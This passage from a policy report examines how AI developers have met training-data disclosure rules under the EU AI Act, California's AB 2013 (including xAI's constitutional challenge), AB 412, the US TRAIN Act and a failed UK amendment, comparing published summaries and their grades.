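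Shen and colleagues want disclosures that people can verify and use, and Orr wants developers to disclose the reasoning behind datasets as well as their contents. Both would ask more of developers than current laws do. Both also criticize vague summaries, so their work doesn't support a developer who wants to publish one or tell the public less.

### What a sincere sceptic would accept

A developer that objects to tracing only because it doubts that tracing is practical could reasonably refuse to identify the owner of every web page, or to guarantee that its training data contained no copy of a given book. It would have little reason to withhold the names of its datasets, the sites it crawled most or the publishers it paid, since it either has this information or could collect it from now on. It might also offer to search for particular titles, perhaps for a small fee and with a warning that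 the search could miss altered copies.

A developer that thinks disclosure is useless should find a short summary annoying but harmless. It might lobby against the paperwork, but suing over it would be odd. xAI's court challenge to California's law relies partly on the claim that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. That is nearly the opposite complaint, because a disclosure that revealed valuable secrets would have to be informative.

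Doubts about tracing training data explain opposition to the most demanding rules fairly well, but not why developers that once published tables of their datasets stopped doing so, since naming a dataset was no harder in 2023 than in 2020.

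## What developers disclosed when European law required it

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has required any developer that releases a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. For the first year, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, had no power to punish violations. Comparing what developers disclosed before and after the AI Office gained that power helps to show whether they are unable or unwilling to describe their training data.

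### What the form asks for

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the standard form that developers must use. The form has three sections, on general information, data sources and data processing. The data sources section is by far the longest.

| Part of the form | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| General information | Its name, the model, the EU release date, the types and rough size of the data, the languages, and the latest collection date |
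| Public datasets | The name of each large one and a link to it, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and whether this is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Their names if these are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Crawled data | Its crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top domains |
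| User data | Whether it trained on users' prompts or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
| Other sources | Anything else, such as books it scanned itself or answers it paid people to write |
| Data processing | How it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content |

The question about size is crude because developers tick one of just three boxes for text, and the top box covers everything above 10 trillion tokens. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard found that Hugging Face ticked the top box for SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, and that Google ticked it for Gemini 3 Pro.

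The Commission's form lets developers withhold the trade secrets they have most reason to protect, including the proportions of their data mixture and the names of publishers that sold them licences. The Commission asks for little about licensed data because the rights holders signed the contracts and already know that developers licensed their work.

A developer has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. Suppose a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, mostly from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It would have to name any dataset larger than 300 billion tokens. At 100,000 tokens per book, the roughly 200,000 pirated books in Books3 come to 20 billion tokens, so the developer would not have to name Books3. *The Ferry at Low Water* could therefore be in Books3 without the novelist learning this from a correctly completed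 form.

The rule on crawled websites requires much more. A developer must list the top 10% of the domain names it scraped for training, ranked by amount of content. Small and medium-sized firms must list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Read literally, the rule would require a large developer that crawled 10 million domains to list a million. The scope of the rule has caused confusion, according to MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. A developer might prefer to list only the biggest sites that together supplied 10% of its text, which could be a few hundred. Pages from Common Crawl don't count towards the list, because the form treats Common Crawl as a public dataset.

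The form partly closes the loophole for synthetic data. If a model on the market generated the data, the developer must name it and link to its summary. If the model isn't on the market, the developer must describe it, including its training data if that is known and rights holders may need the information.

The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that developers answer rights holders' questions about domains that are not on the list. A rights holder could ask whether a developer had scraped works she had posted on a particular site and used them for training. The novelist could ask about the opening chapter she posted on her own website, but the recommendation doesn't cover the copy of her book in the pirate library.

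### Dates and penalties

A developer must publish the summary by the time it releases the model in the EU. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. They may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover, if they explain why.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to order corrections and fine a large developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Office checks whether the developer completed the form properly, but not whether a particular book was in the data.

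### The first five summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026, nearly six months after the duty began. They looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They found four from other developers, along with a similar document that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model. They graded all five in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI).

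The researchers broke the form down into 242 questions, such as whether the developer had given a contact address. A good answer scored 1, a partial one 0.5 and a poor or missing one 0, and more important questions carried more weight. They averaged the scores into two percentages. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score measures whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it.

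| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative, a public consortium | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI, an image-model company | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft's document left out the questions about user data. Instead of stating whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The low score is a fair description of the document, but it doesn't show that Microsoft broke the law, because Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024 and didn't have to publish a summary until August 2027. Blankvoort and colleagues were also unsure whether Microsoft had meant the document as a summary.

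### How the count grew

Some leading developers began publishing summaries as enforcement approached. Shortly before August, Maynard had found summaries for eleven models, including some from Google, Meta and OpenAI, but still none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office could start issuing fines.

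On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab, the group at Trinity College Dublin where Blankvoort and Pandit work, reported that it had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing. By then Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had published too. The lab's running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 missing ones by early December. In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December it had also graded summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

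The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the proportion of models with a summary hardly changed, going from 66% to 63%. These figures are rough because the lab started counting some closely related models separately, and because the 80 models include old Microsoft ones that don't need a summary until 2027.

The table below gives the lab's December grades for one recent model or model family from each of nine developers. The last column counts the models for which the lab could not find a summary but thinks the developer owes one.

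| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Summaries missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ | 6 |
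| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ | 0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI account for 24 of the 46 missing summaries. Maynard thought most of the gaps he found were due to the extra time allowed for older models. The extra time can't explain why summaries are still missing for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and for many of the other models.

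A missing summary isn't necessarily a sign of secrecy, though. The lab lists four of IBM's Granite models as lacking one, yet IBM had perfect scores for data in the 2025 transparency index. The Commission also lets one summary cover several models if its contents would be identical for each. And some summaries may exist but not have been found, because the EU keeps no central register. The lab found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act, not in its model documentation.

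### What the frontier summaries leave out

Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is typical. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5*, the summary describes Anthropic's crawlers adequately but gives too little detail about what they collected. Common Crawl is the only dataset it describes. It doesn't list the services from which Anthropic took user data or the models that generated its synthetic data. The lab gave the summary 56% for transparency and 49% for usefulness.

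Vague wording makes some answers hard to use. The form asks when the developer last collected data. The lab quotes Anthropic as writing that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, which leaves open whether it collected other data later. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, so a reader can't tell whether it did.

The most important omission is the list of crawled domains, which the form explicitly requests. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had said which websites it crawled. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude, but Anthropic's summary names no scraped domains. No summary mentioned a data source that was the subject of a lawsuit over AI training.

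Most developers that used Common Crawl also didn't say which of its periodic snapshots of the web they used. Anyone can look up which pages a snapshot contains, so if the developer named it, the novelist could check whether it included her website. Without the name, she learns only that the developer used some part of a very large archive.

The summaries contain some new information, and Maynard considers the answers about user data the most revealing. OpenAI and Meta say they trained on user data, and OpenAI lists ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, as sources. The developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 say they used none. OpenAI's summary is therefore more useful to a ChatGPT user concerned about privacy than to a novelist.

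### How far to trust the grades

The grades are stricter than the law because Blankvoort and colleagues treated the form's optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers that volunteered more information. A developer that did only what the law requires would lose marks, so a C does not mean that the developer broke the law.

The grades also favour developers with simple data. If a developer truthfully answers that it did no crawling, the follow-up questions don't apply and it can get full marks for that part. Bria trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little information. The Swiss team behind Apertus relied on public datasets and did no crawling of its own. OpenAI has to account for crawled pages, licensed data, user data and synthetic data, so it has many more ways to lose marks. The gap between an A and a C therefore exaggerates how much these developers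 differed in their willingness to disclose.

In the original study, one researcher scored each document and another checked the scores, and they recorded no disagreements. Because the second researcher didn't score the documents independently, this is weak evidence that other people would have given the same marks. The researchers also chose the weights themselves, and different weights could easily erase a half-grade gap, such as the one between xAI and Anthropic for usefulness.

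SmolLM3 lost some marks for presentation because its summary was an interactive web page that was hard to save. But the frontier developers did much worse than the Swiss team because of what they wrote about their data. For the transparency of the document itself, as opposed to its contents, the researchers gave Apertus and Phi-4 the same score, 87.04%. The lab's assessment of GPT-5.5 (2026) gives OpenAI's summary that score too.

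The finding about crawled domains doesn't depend on the scoring. Any developer that trained on data from its own crawler must include the list in its summary, and anyone can check whether it's there.

Developers fill in the form themselves, and no outside auditor confirms their answers, as Maynard points out, so a summary can get a good grade and still be false. A developer could raise its grade by falsely ticking "no" for user data.

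### What the companies said

Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Mistral did not respond.

This explanation is partly believable. The domain rule is ambiguous, and a large company's lawyers might want to settle what it means before publishing a list they can't take back. But Google and OpenAI had received the form about six months earlier, and most of it is easy to understand. A company can work out whether it trained on more than 10 trillion tokens without legal advice. Both companies could have published the simple answers and explained what they were unsure about.

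Before Google published a summary, it described its training data in the model card released with Gemini 3 Pro. The card listed broad categories, including data from Google's workforce and synthetic data. The advocacy group Open Future, which had proposed a more detailed form than the one the Commission adopted, argued in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that such descriptions didn't meet even the Commission's weaker standard. The card does show that Google was willing to disclose something about its data in its own words, without answering the form's questions.

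### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the EU, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reported on requests to dozens of companies, probably the same requests.

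Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent companies two sets of questions. In the first, on security, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored the use of models after release. In the second, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules.

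The copyright questions relate to training data, though Virkkunen did not say that the Commission had asked for the data itself. She said the questions went to developers that had not published the form or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. A developer that had published a vague summary and replied to the informal questions may have received no copyright request. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they were among them, and none immediately replied.

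Companies must answer a formal request. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply. No outcome on training data is public yet. In early December the AI Accountability Lab said the AI Office was still investigating the summaries, and it reported no fines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had meanwhile questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Three or four months is a short time for a regulator with new powers, so the lack of a fine doesn't show that the AI Office accepts vague summaries.

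### Ability and willingness

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that if small open developers can complete the form, well-funded AI companies should be able to as well. But the open developers had simpler data to describe, so Nvidia and Adobe, both large American companies that sell products commercially, make a better comparison. Nvidia got a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, and Adobe got a C+ and a B+ for Firefly. These grades are only slightly better than the frontier developers', and Nvidia can more easily be open because it earns most of its money from chips.

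In January researchers could find no training data summary from any of the six frontier developers they prioritised. By early August all six had published at least one. The main change was that the AI Office was about to gain the power to fine them. The summaries consist largely of ticked boxes and general descriptions, which wouldn't have taken a year to prepare, so the delay probably wasn't because the developers needed time to go through their records.

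The difficulty of tracing data could explain some of the gaps. A developer may not know the terms attached to every page it scraped, but it only has to list domain names on the form, and its crawlers already have those. Developers that found the 10% rule confusing could still have published a short list and explained how they chose the sites, but as of August none had.

Fear of competitors doesn't explain the omissions very well either. The form already doesn't require developers to disclose the data mixture or the names of licensors. A list of domains might help a rival, but the version of Common Crawl would help very little, since anyone can download every version. Knowing the version would help website owners much more, because they could then look for their own pages in it. One would expect a developer worried about claims to leave the version out, but the form doesn't explicitly require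 it, and some developers may not have thought to include it.

The risk of copyright lawsuits can't explain every omission. In its summary for Grok, xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material from the training data, even though the form has a section on illegal content. Describing that filtering would not have helped an author sue. xAI may have left it out through carelessness or because it had little filtering to describe.

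The frontier developers published vague summaries, which is roughly how the firm with pirated books behaved in the invented calculation earlier. But a firm that had licensed every book and merely disliked paperwork might do the same. If the AI Office rejected a vague summary and demanded the list of domains, the firm with licensed books would have little reason to refuse, while the firm with pirated books might prefer to risk the fine.

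## How developers met disclosure laws and bills in the United States and Britain

California enacted a training data law, AB 2013, in September 2024, and developers had to comply from 1 January 2026, seven months before the EU could fine anyone. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code requires a developer to post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its own website. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, but there is no standard form for it.

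The law applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. It also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*). It exempts a few security, aviation and defence systems but has no size threshold, so a two-person start-up has the same duty as Google. Fixed costs with no threshold usually favour large firms, but this law probably gives them little advantage because developers have so far met the duty with very short documents.

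AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. The blog post *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative analysis named the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce it, and that the state's Justice Department asked for money from that law's fund to monitor compliance. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that, as of January, the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor taken action against anyone.

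### What the developers posted

OpenAI's entire disclosure, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, covers all its systems in under 300 words. The table lists OpenAI's answers beside the twelve topics.

| Topic in the law | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners' data, and material from users, trainers and researchers; no names |
| Purpose | To help its systems "better understand human language and the world" |
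| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademark or patent | Some data "may be protected by copyright" and some is in the public domain |
| Purchase or licence | Some data comes through partnerships with third parties |
| Personal information | Some data "may include" it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data "may include" it |
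| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| Collection period | From about 2018, and still continuing |
| First use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI addresses every topic, but several of its answers are inconclusive. The law requires developers to state whether their datasets include copyrighted material, and OpenAI says only that its datasets may. It almost certainly knows, since it is defending its use of newspapers and books in a New York court. The date it gives for first use is also odd, because it had trained GPT-2 by 2019 and GPT-3 by 2020. OpenAI may be referring only to the systems that the law covers.

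The woman who wrote *The Ferry at Low Water* can do almost nothing with OpenAI's disclosure. She might have learned from a collection period that a developer stopped gathering text before her book went online, but OpenAI's period runs from 2018 to the present, so it rules out very little.

Anthropic's disclosure was somewhat fuller than OpenAI's. Sokhansanj describes both companies' documents as high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that both stopped well short of details about particular datasets. Model Republic's blog post *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that the title of Anthropic's file still contained the word "DRAFT", and that a detection tool rated the text as machine-written. The leftover label suggests that Anthropic didn't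 take great care over the document. The tool's rating is weaker evidence of this, because such tools make mistakes and a machine-written summary can be accurate.

xAI also posted a summary, even though it was suing to block the law. According to Popular AI, it names broad groups of sources such as public internet data and third-party material. Small developers weren't necessarily more forthcoming. Inflection AI, in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), goes through the topics under numbered headings, which makes it easier to check, but gives its sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

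Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's note, observes that many developers seemed to be waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to post documents they could copy. Without guidance from the attorney general, the two companies were in effect setting the standard for other developers. Neither had to lobby for this, because the legislature left "high-level" undefined and the companies that moved first chose a lenient reading.

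OpenAI's European summary named ChatGPT and Codex as sources of user data, while its California disclosure referred only to information that users provide. The EU's form led to more detail because it includes a question about which services the data came from, which makes a general answer visibly incomplete. California gives developers a list of topics, so they can write a general paragraph that hides the omission.

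### xAI's three claims

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that AB 2013 takes its property, is too vague to follow and forces it to speak.

The property claim concerns trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has held can count as property. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. If a state makes a company publish a trade secret, the company can't make it secret again. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public".

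The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide makers. The Supreme Court found that the government takes a trade secret if it discloses information that the owner reasonably expected to stay confidential, for instance because officials had promised secrecy. California replied that xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny", even though generative AI was new. xAI quotes this reply in a brief it filed in another case, *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), and argues that California's reasoning would leave no trade secret safe.

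xAI has a point here. Almost any company could foresee some regulation, and that shouldn't be enough to cost it every secret it has. Sokhansanj adds that the law's reach back to 2022 helps xAI, because developers built some of those models before they knew of any duty to disclose. But xAI also has to show that the law forces out something valuable. California's lawyers say it has not identified a single specific secret that it would have to publish, and the general summaries already on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites make this harder for xAI to do.

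PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that xAI, in arguing that the law is vague, asked whether it could list "the Internet" as a source or had to name particular sites, such as the Library of Congress. This argument is in tension with xAI's property claim, because xAI would lose no secrets if "the Internet" were a sufficient answer. xAI could fairly respond that it can't know which reading the attorney general will enforce until it is too late.

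### The speech claim and the March ruling

The First Amendment protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak. How much protection xAI gets depends on which of three tests a court applies.

| Test | What a disclosure law must satisfy | Who favours it for AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed review | It requires factual, uncontroversial information and isn't unduly burdensome | California and its supporters |
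| Intermediate scrutiny | It directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary | The district court |
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | xAI |

Courts usually apply the weaker tests to commercial speech. xAI argues that this category covers only speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement, and says it doesn't advertise its datasets. It warns that if consumers' interest in a fact were enough to justify forced disclosure, a state could make Rolex explain its prices or make a carmaker admit that it prefers a competitor's car. In its brief, xAI also calls its training process "the secret sauce" behind its models.

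Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in Los Angeles refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his ruling at length. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. Someone who wants medical answers from a chatbot, for example, might want to know whether it was trained on medical data. xAI had argued that California was trying to influence its models' political slant by exposing bias in their data. Bernal found no support for this in the statute, and noted that the language xAI objected to came from a labour federation that had backed the bill.

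He then applied intermediate scrutiny. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about datasets to judge a model. On vagueness, he remarked that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint, and that a list of topics can be clear enough without being complete.

Although the ruling favored California, Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on the speech claim. Further evidence might show that high-level summaries do little for consumers, or that California could have achieved its aim with a narrower law. This gives xAI an incentive to prove that the summaries are useless to the public while also maintaining that they are valuable to competitors. Both can be true, since a rival's engineers might learn a lot from a list of sources that means nothing to someone choosing a chatbot. But the vaguer the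 summary, the less plausible it is that anyone learns much from it.

California has the opposite problem, because its lawyers are defending the law by stressing that it requires only high-level descriptions. The more firmly they argue this, the harder it will be for the attorney general to tell OpenAI later that its 300 words aren't enough, so the state could win the case and still have a law that doesn't help the novelist.

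### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In May it argued that Bernal had relied on speculation about what California might someday prove, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The objection is a serious one, because under intermediate scrutiny the state has to justify its law. In July, Bonta's lawyers called the summaries "classic commercial speech", in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). xAI answered in September that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect.

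Three judges heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November. It will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and the duty to publish remains in force meanwhile.

A Ninth Circuit ruling on two California climate disclosure laws, issued nine days before the hearing, may be the best guide to the outcome. The court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the electricity they buy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). It found that requiring companies to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, or to publish an assessment of their climate-related financial risks, was probably unconstitutional. The court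 applied intermediate scrutiny to the permitted reports, which it treated as commercial speech, and strict scrutiny to the other two requirements.

Most of AB 2013 resembles the part that survived, because it covers facts a developer knows, such as when it collected its data, how it processed the data and whether it used synthetic text. Copyright may be the weakest topic. The court objected to the reports on suppliers partly because companies would have to rely on other people's data or on estimates, and a developer would face a similar problem if it had to state who holds the rights in billions of scraped pages. But the law requires developers to state only whether their datasets contain any protected material, which every developer of a large language model can do.

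The Supreme Court could change the rules for disclosure laws generally. Bernal followed a Ninth Circuit decision upholding an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain their prices. The drug industry has asked the Court to review that decision, and xAI filed a brief supporting the request. On 22 June the Court invited the federal government's views, which it does for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). Morgan, who works for the Washington Legal Foundation, reads the invitation as a sign that the Court is thinking about taking the case.

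### Why safety laws are at risk too

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make frontier developers disclose safety information. If the Ninth Circuit accepts xAI's speech claim in full, companies could use the same argument against all of these laws. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, call a win for xAI "a roadmap" for such challenges. Both work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that joined eighteen other organisations and a group of scholars in filing a brief supporting California. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies more grounds to sue than relaxed review.

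These campaigners have a reason to raise the alarm, but Rashkovich told Transformer that he expected the courts to lean towards California. A spokesman for another group that signed the brief said xAI's chances were "probably pretty low".

The other two claims threaten safety laws less. Sokhansanj notes that California's main safety law, SB 53, lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. A company would therefore struggle to argue that the state had taken its property. A ruling that AB 2013 is too vague would depend on that law's wording.

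The climate decision suggests that safety laws might be more vulnerable in court than AB 2013. The court distinguished reports of past emissions from assessments of future climate risk, because the assessments require predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject. A list of datasets is much more like a report of past emissions. A developer's public account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk looks more like an assessment of climate risk, though a state could reply that the risk of an engineered pandemic is less contested than climate policy. On this reading, a court could strike down the kind of safety law that several developers say they want while upholding AB 2013, which developers say they dislike.

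A company that liked safety rules and objected only to revealing its data would have reason to rely on the narrower claims, but xAI made the broad one as well. Rashkovich thinks one could plausibly conclude that xAI doesn't want any government disclosure requirements for AI. The choice doesn't prove that, because lawyers routinely plead every argument available. But xAI went further when it intervened in the Oregon case, where it argued for strict scrutiny of a law under which companies report to a state agency. A developer worried only about competitors would mostly object to publication, while xAI's argument, if it succeeded, could also protect developers from reporting to a regulator in confidence.

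OpenAI and Anthropic didn't sue. They may be more willing than xAI to disclose, or they may only have found an easy way to comply. Their response to a bill that general descriptions wouldn't satisfy is better evidence of their willingness.

### AB 412 and the right to an answer

AB 412, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they had trained on and answer owners who asked, which is close to what the novelist wants. Under the original text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), an owner who didn't get a list or a notification could sue for $1,000 per violation or her actual losses, whichever was greater, plus legal costs. She could also ask a court to order the developer to comply.

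That sum is only a little above $750, the usual minimum award in a federal copyright suit, and a court can award far more. Anthropic paid about $3,000 per work in the *Bartz* settlement. If courts couldn't also order a developer to answer, one that expected to owe that much might prefer to pay $1,000 and say nothing.

In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told California legislators that they shouldn't require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in a training set, according to *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025). Gray said AI companies were working more closely with rights holders, citing OpenAI's contract with the Associated Press, and suggested that legislators look at specific uses of AI such as deepfakes.

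Neither point is about whether OpenAI could search its data. The contract with the Associated Press helps a news agency that has lawyers and a large archive to sell. A novelist with one book has no such bargaining power, and knowing that her book was in the data is one of the few things that would give her some. Deepfakes are a problem with what models produce, so a rule against them would not make training data more transparent.

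The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a better case against the bill in 2025. It argued that developers could not realistically identify every registered work in their data, because no complete, searchable database matches copyright registrations to text on the web. It also said that large companies could pay for lawyers and licences while start-ups would give up, so the bill would strengthen the Big Tech companies it was aimed at. The Foundation has long defended fair use against copyright owners, and its objection can't be dismissed as a developer's self-interest.

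The objection holds against a duty to list every work unprompted, because someone would have to match billions of pages against registration records that often contain little more than a title and a name. It is much weaker against a duty to answer questions, because the novelist who asks about *The Ferry at Low Water* can supply both the registration number and the text to search for.

The concern about start-ups is stronger. If a firm with $20 million in annual revenue failed to answer requests from 5,000 owners, at $1,000 each it would owe $5 million, a quarter of its revenue. The same amount would be 0.01% of revenue for a firm earning $50 billion. A small company that fine-tunes a downloaded model may also be unable to answer, because it never had the original training data. Legislators could address both problems by amending the bill to exempt small firms and put the duty on whoever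 first trained the model. Neither problem applies to OpenAI, which has both the money and the data.

If the Foundation is right that AB 412 would entrench large companies, OpenAI argued against its own commercial advantage, which counts against the view that it wants rules to keep rivals out. OpenAI may simply have disagreed with the Foundation about who would suffer. The more likely explanation is that giving the answers the bill required would have hurt OpenAI more than the bill would have hurt its rivals, especially since many authors and publishers were already suing it.

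The bill had stalled in the state Senate by the time Gray testified. Bauer-Kahan put it off in July 2025 so that legislators could return to it in 2026.

### The TRAIN Act

A bill in Congress would reach a similar result through the courts. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, introduced the TRAIN Act in 2024 and again in July 2025, the second time with Republican co-sponsors. A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work could ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena. The developer would then have to hand over copies of her works from its training data, or records that identified them. If the developer didn't comply, courts would presume it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. Performers' and musicians' groups, including SAG-AFTRA and the Recording Academy, support the bill.

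The mechanism avoids the Foundation's main objection because it doesn't require anyone to catalogue the whole web. It would also cost the novelist much less than suing and going through discovery. If she found her book in a pirate library that developers are known to have used, she would probably have enough reason to ask.

However, the presumption may not be enough to make a developer comply with the subpoena. After *Bartz*, the source of a book can matter more than whether a developer trained on it. A developer that took the novel from a pirate library might refuse the subpoena because its records could reveal the piracy. It could then accept the presumption that it had copied the book and argue that training is fair use. To prevent this, courts would have to enforce the subpoena itself, or Congress could extend the presumption to cover how the developer got the work.

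### Britain's transparency amendment

British legislators came close to passing a disclosure rule in 2025. The government had proposed letting developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. While ministers considered responses to the proposal, Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, tried to amend a bill on data use to make developers tell copyright owners which of their works they had used. The Lords backed her by 272 votes to 125 in May. The government used its Commons majority to remove the amendment, and the bill went back and forth between the two houses until the Lords gave way in June.

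Ministers said they did not oppose transparency but wanted to address it in a wider settlement on copyright. The final Act required them only to publish an economic assessment and a report within nine months. In that report, published in March 2026, the government dropped its preference for the opt-out plan but did not commit to a disclosure law.

The developers had asked for more freedom than the government first offered. In their responses to its consultation, OpenAI preferred a broad exception for training to one with an opt-out, and Google warned that excessive transparency requirements could hold back AI development and make Britain less competitive. The competitiveness argument has some force against strict copyright rules, since a developer can train its models in another country, but less against disclosure rules. The EU and California tie their disclosure duties to a model's release,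 so a developer can't avoid them by training elsewhere, and Britain could do the same.

A broad exception would also have removed most of the risk that a British court would hold developers liable for what they disclosed. If lawsuits in Britain were their only worry, they could have offered full disclosure in exchange for the exception. But a list of works disclosed in Britain would be just as useful to a plaintiff in the United States.

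## How each company's stance on safety rules compares with its stance on data disclosure

A company can call for AI regulation for years without facing a rule that would bind it, so its response to a specific bill is better evidence of what it will accept. In 2024, the leading developers had a California safety bill to respond to.

### Safety bills in California and New York

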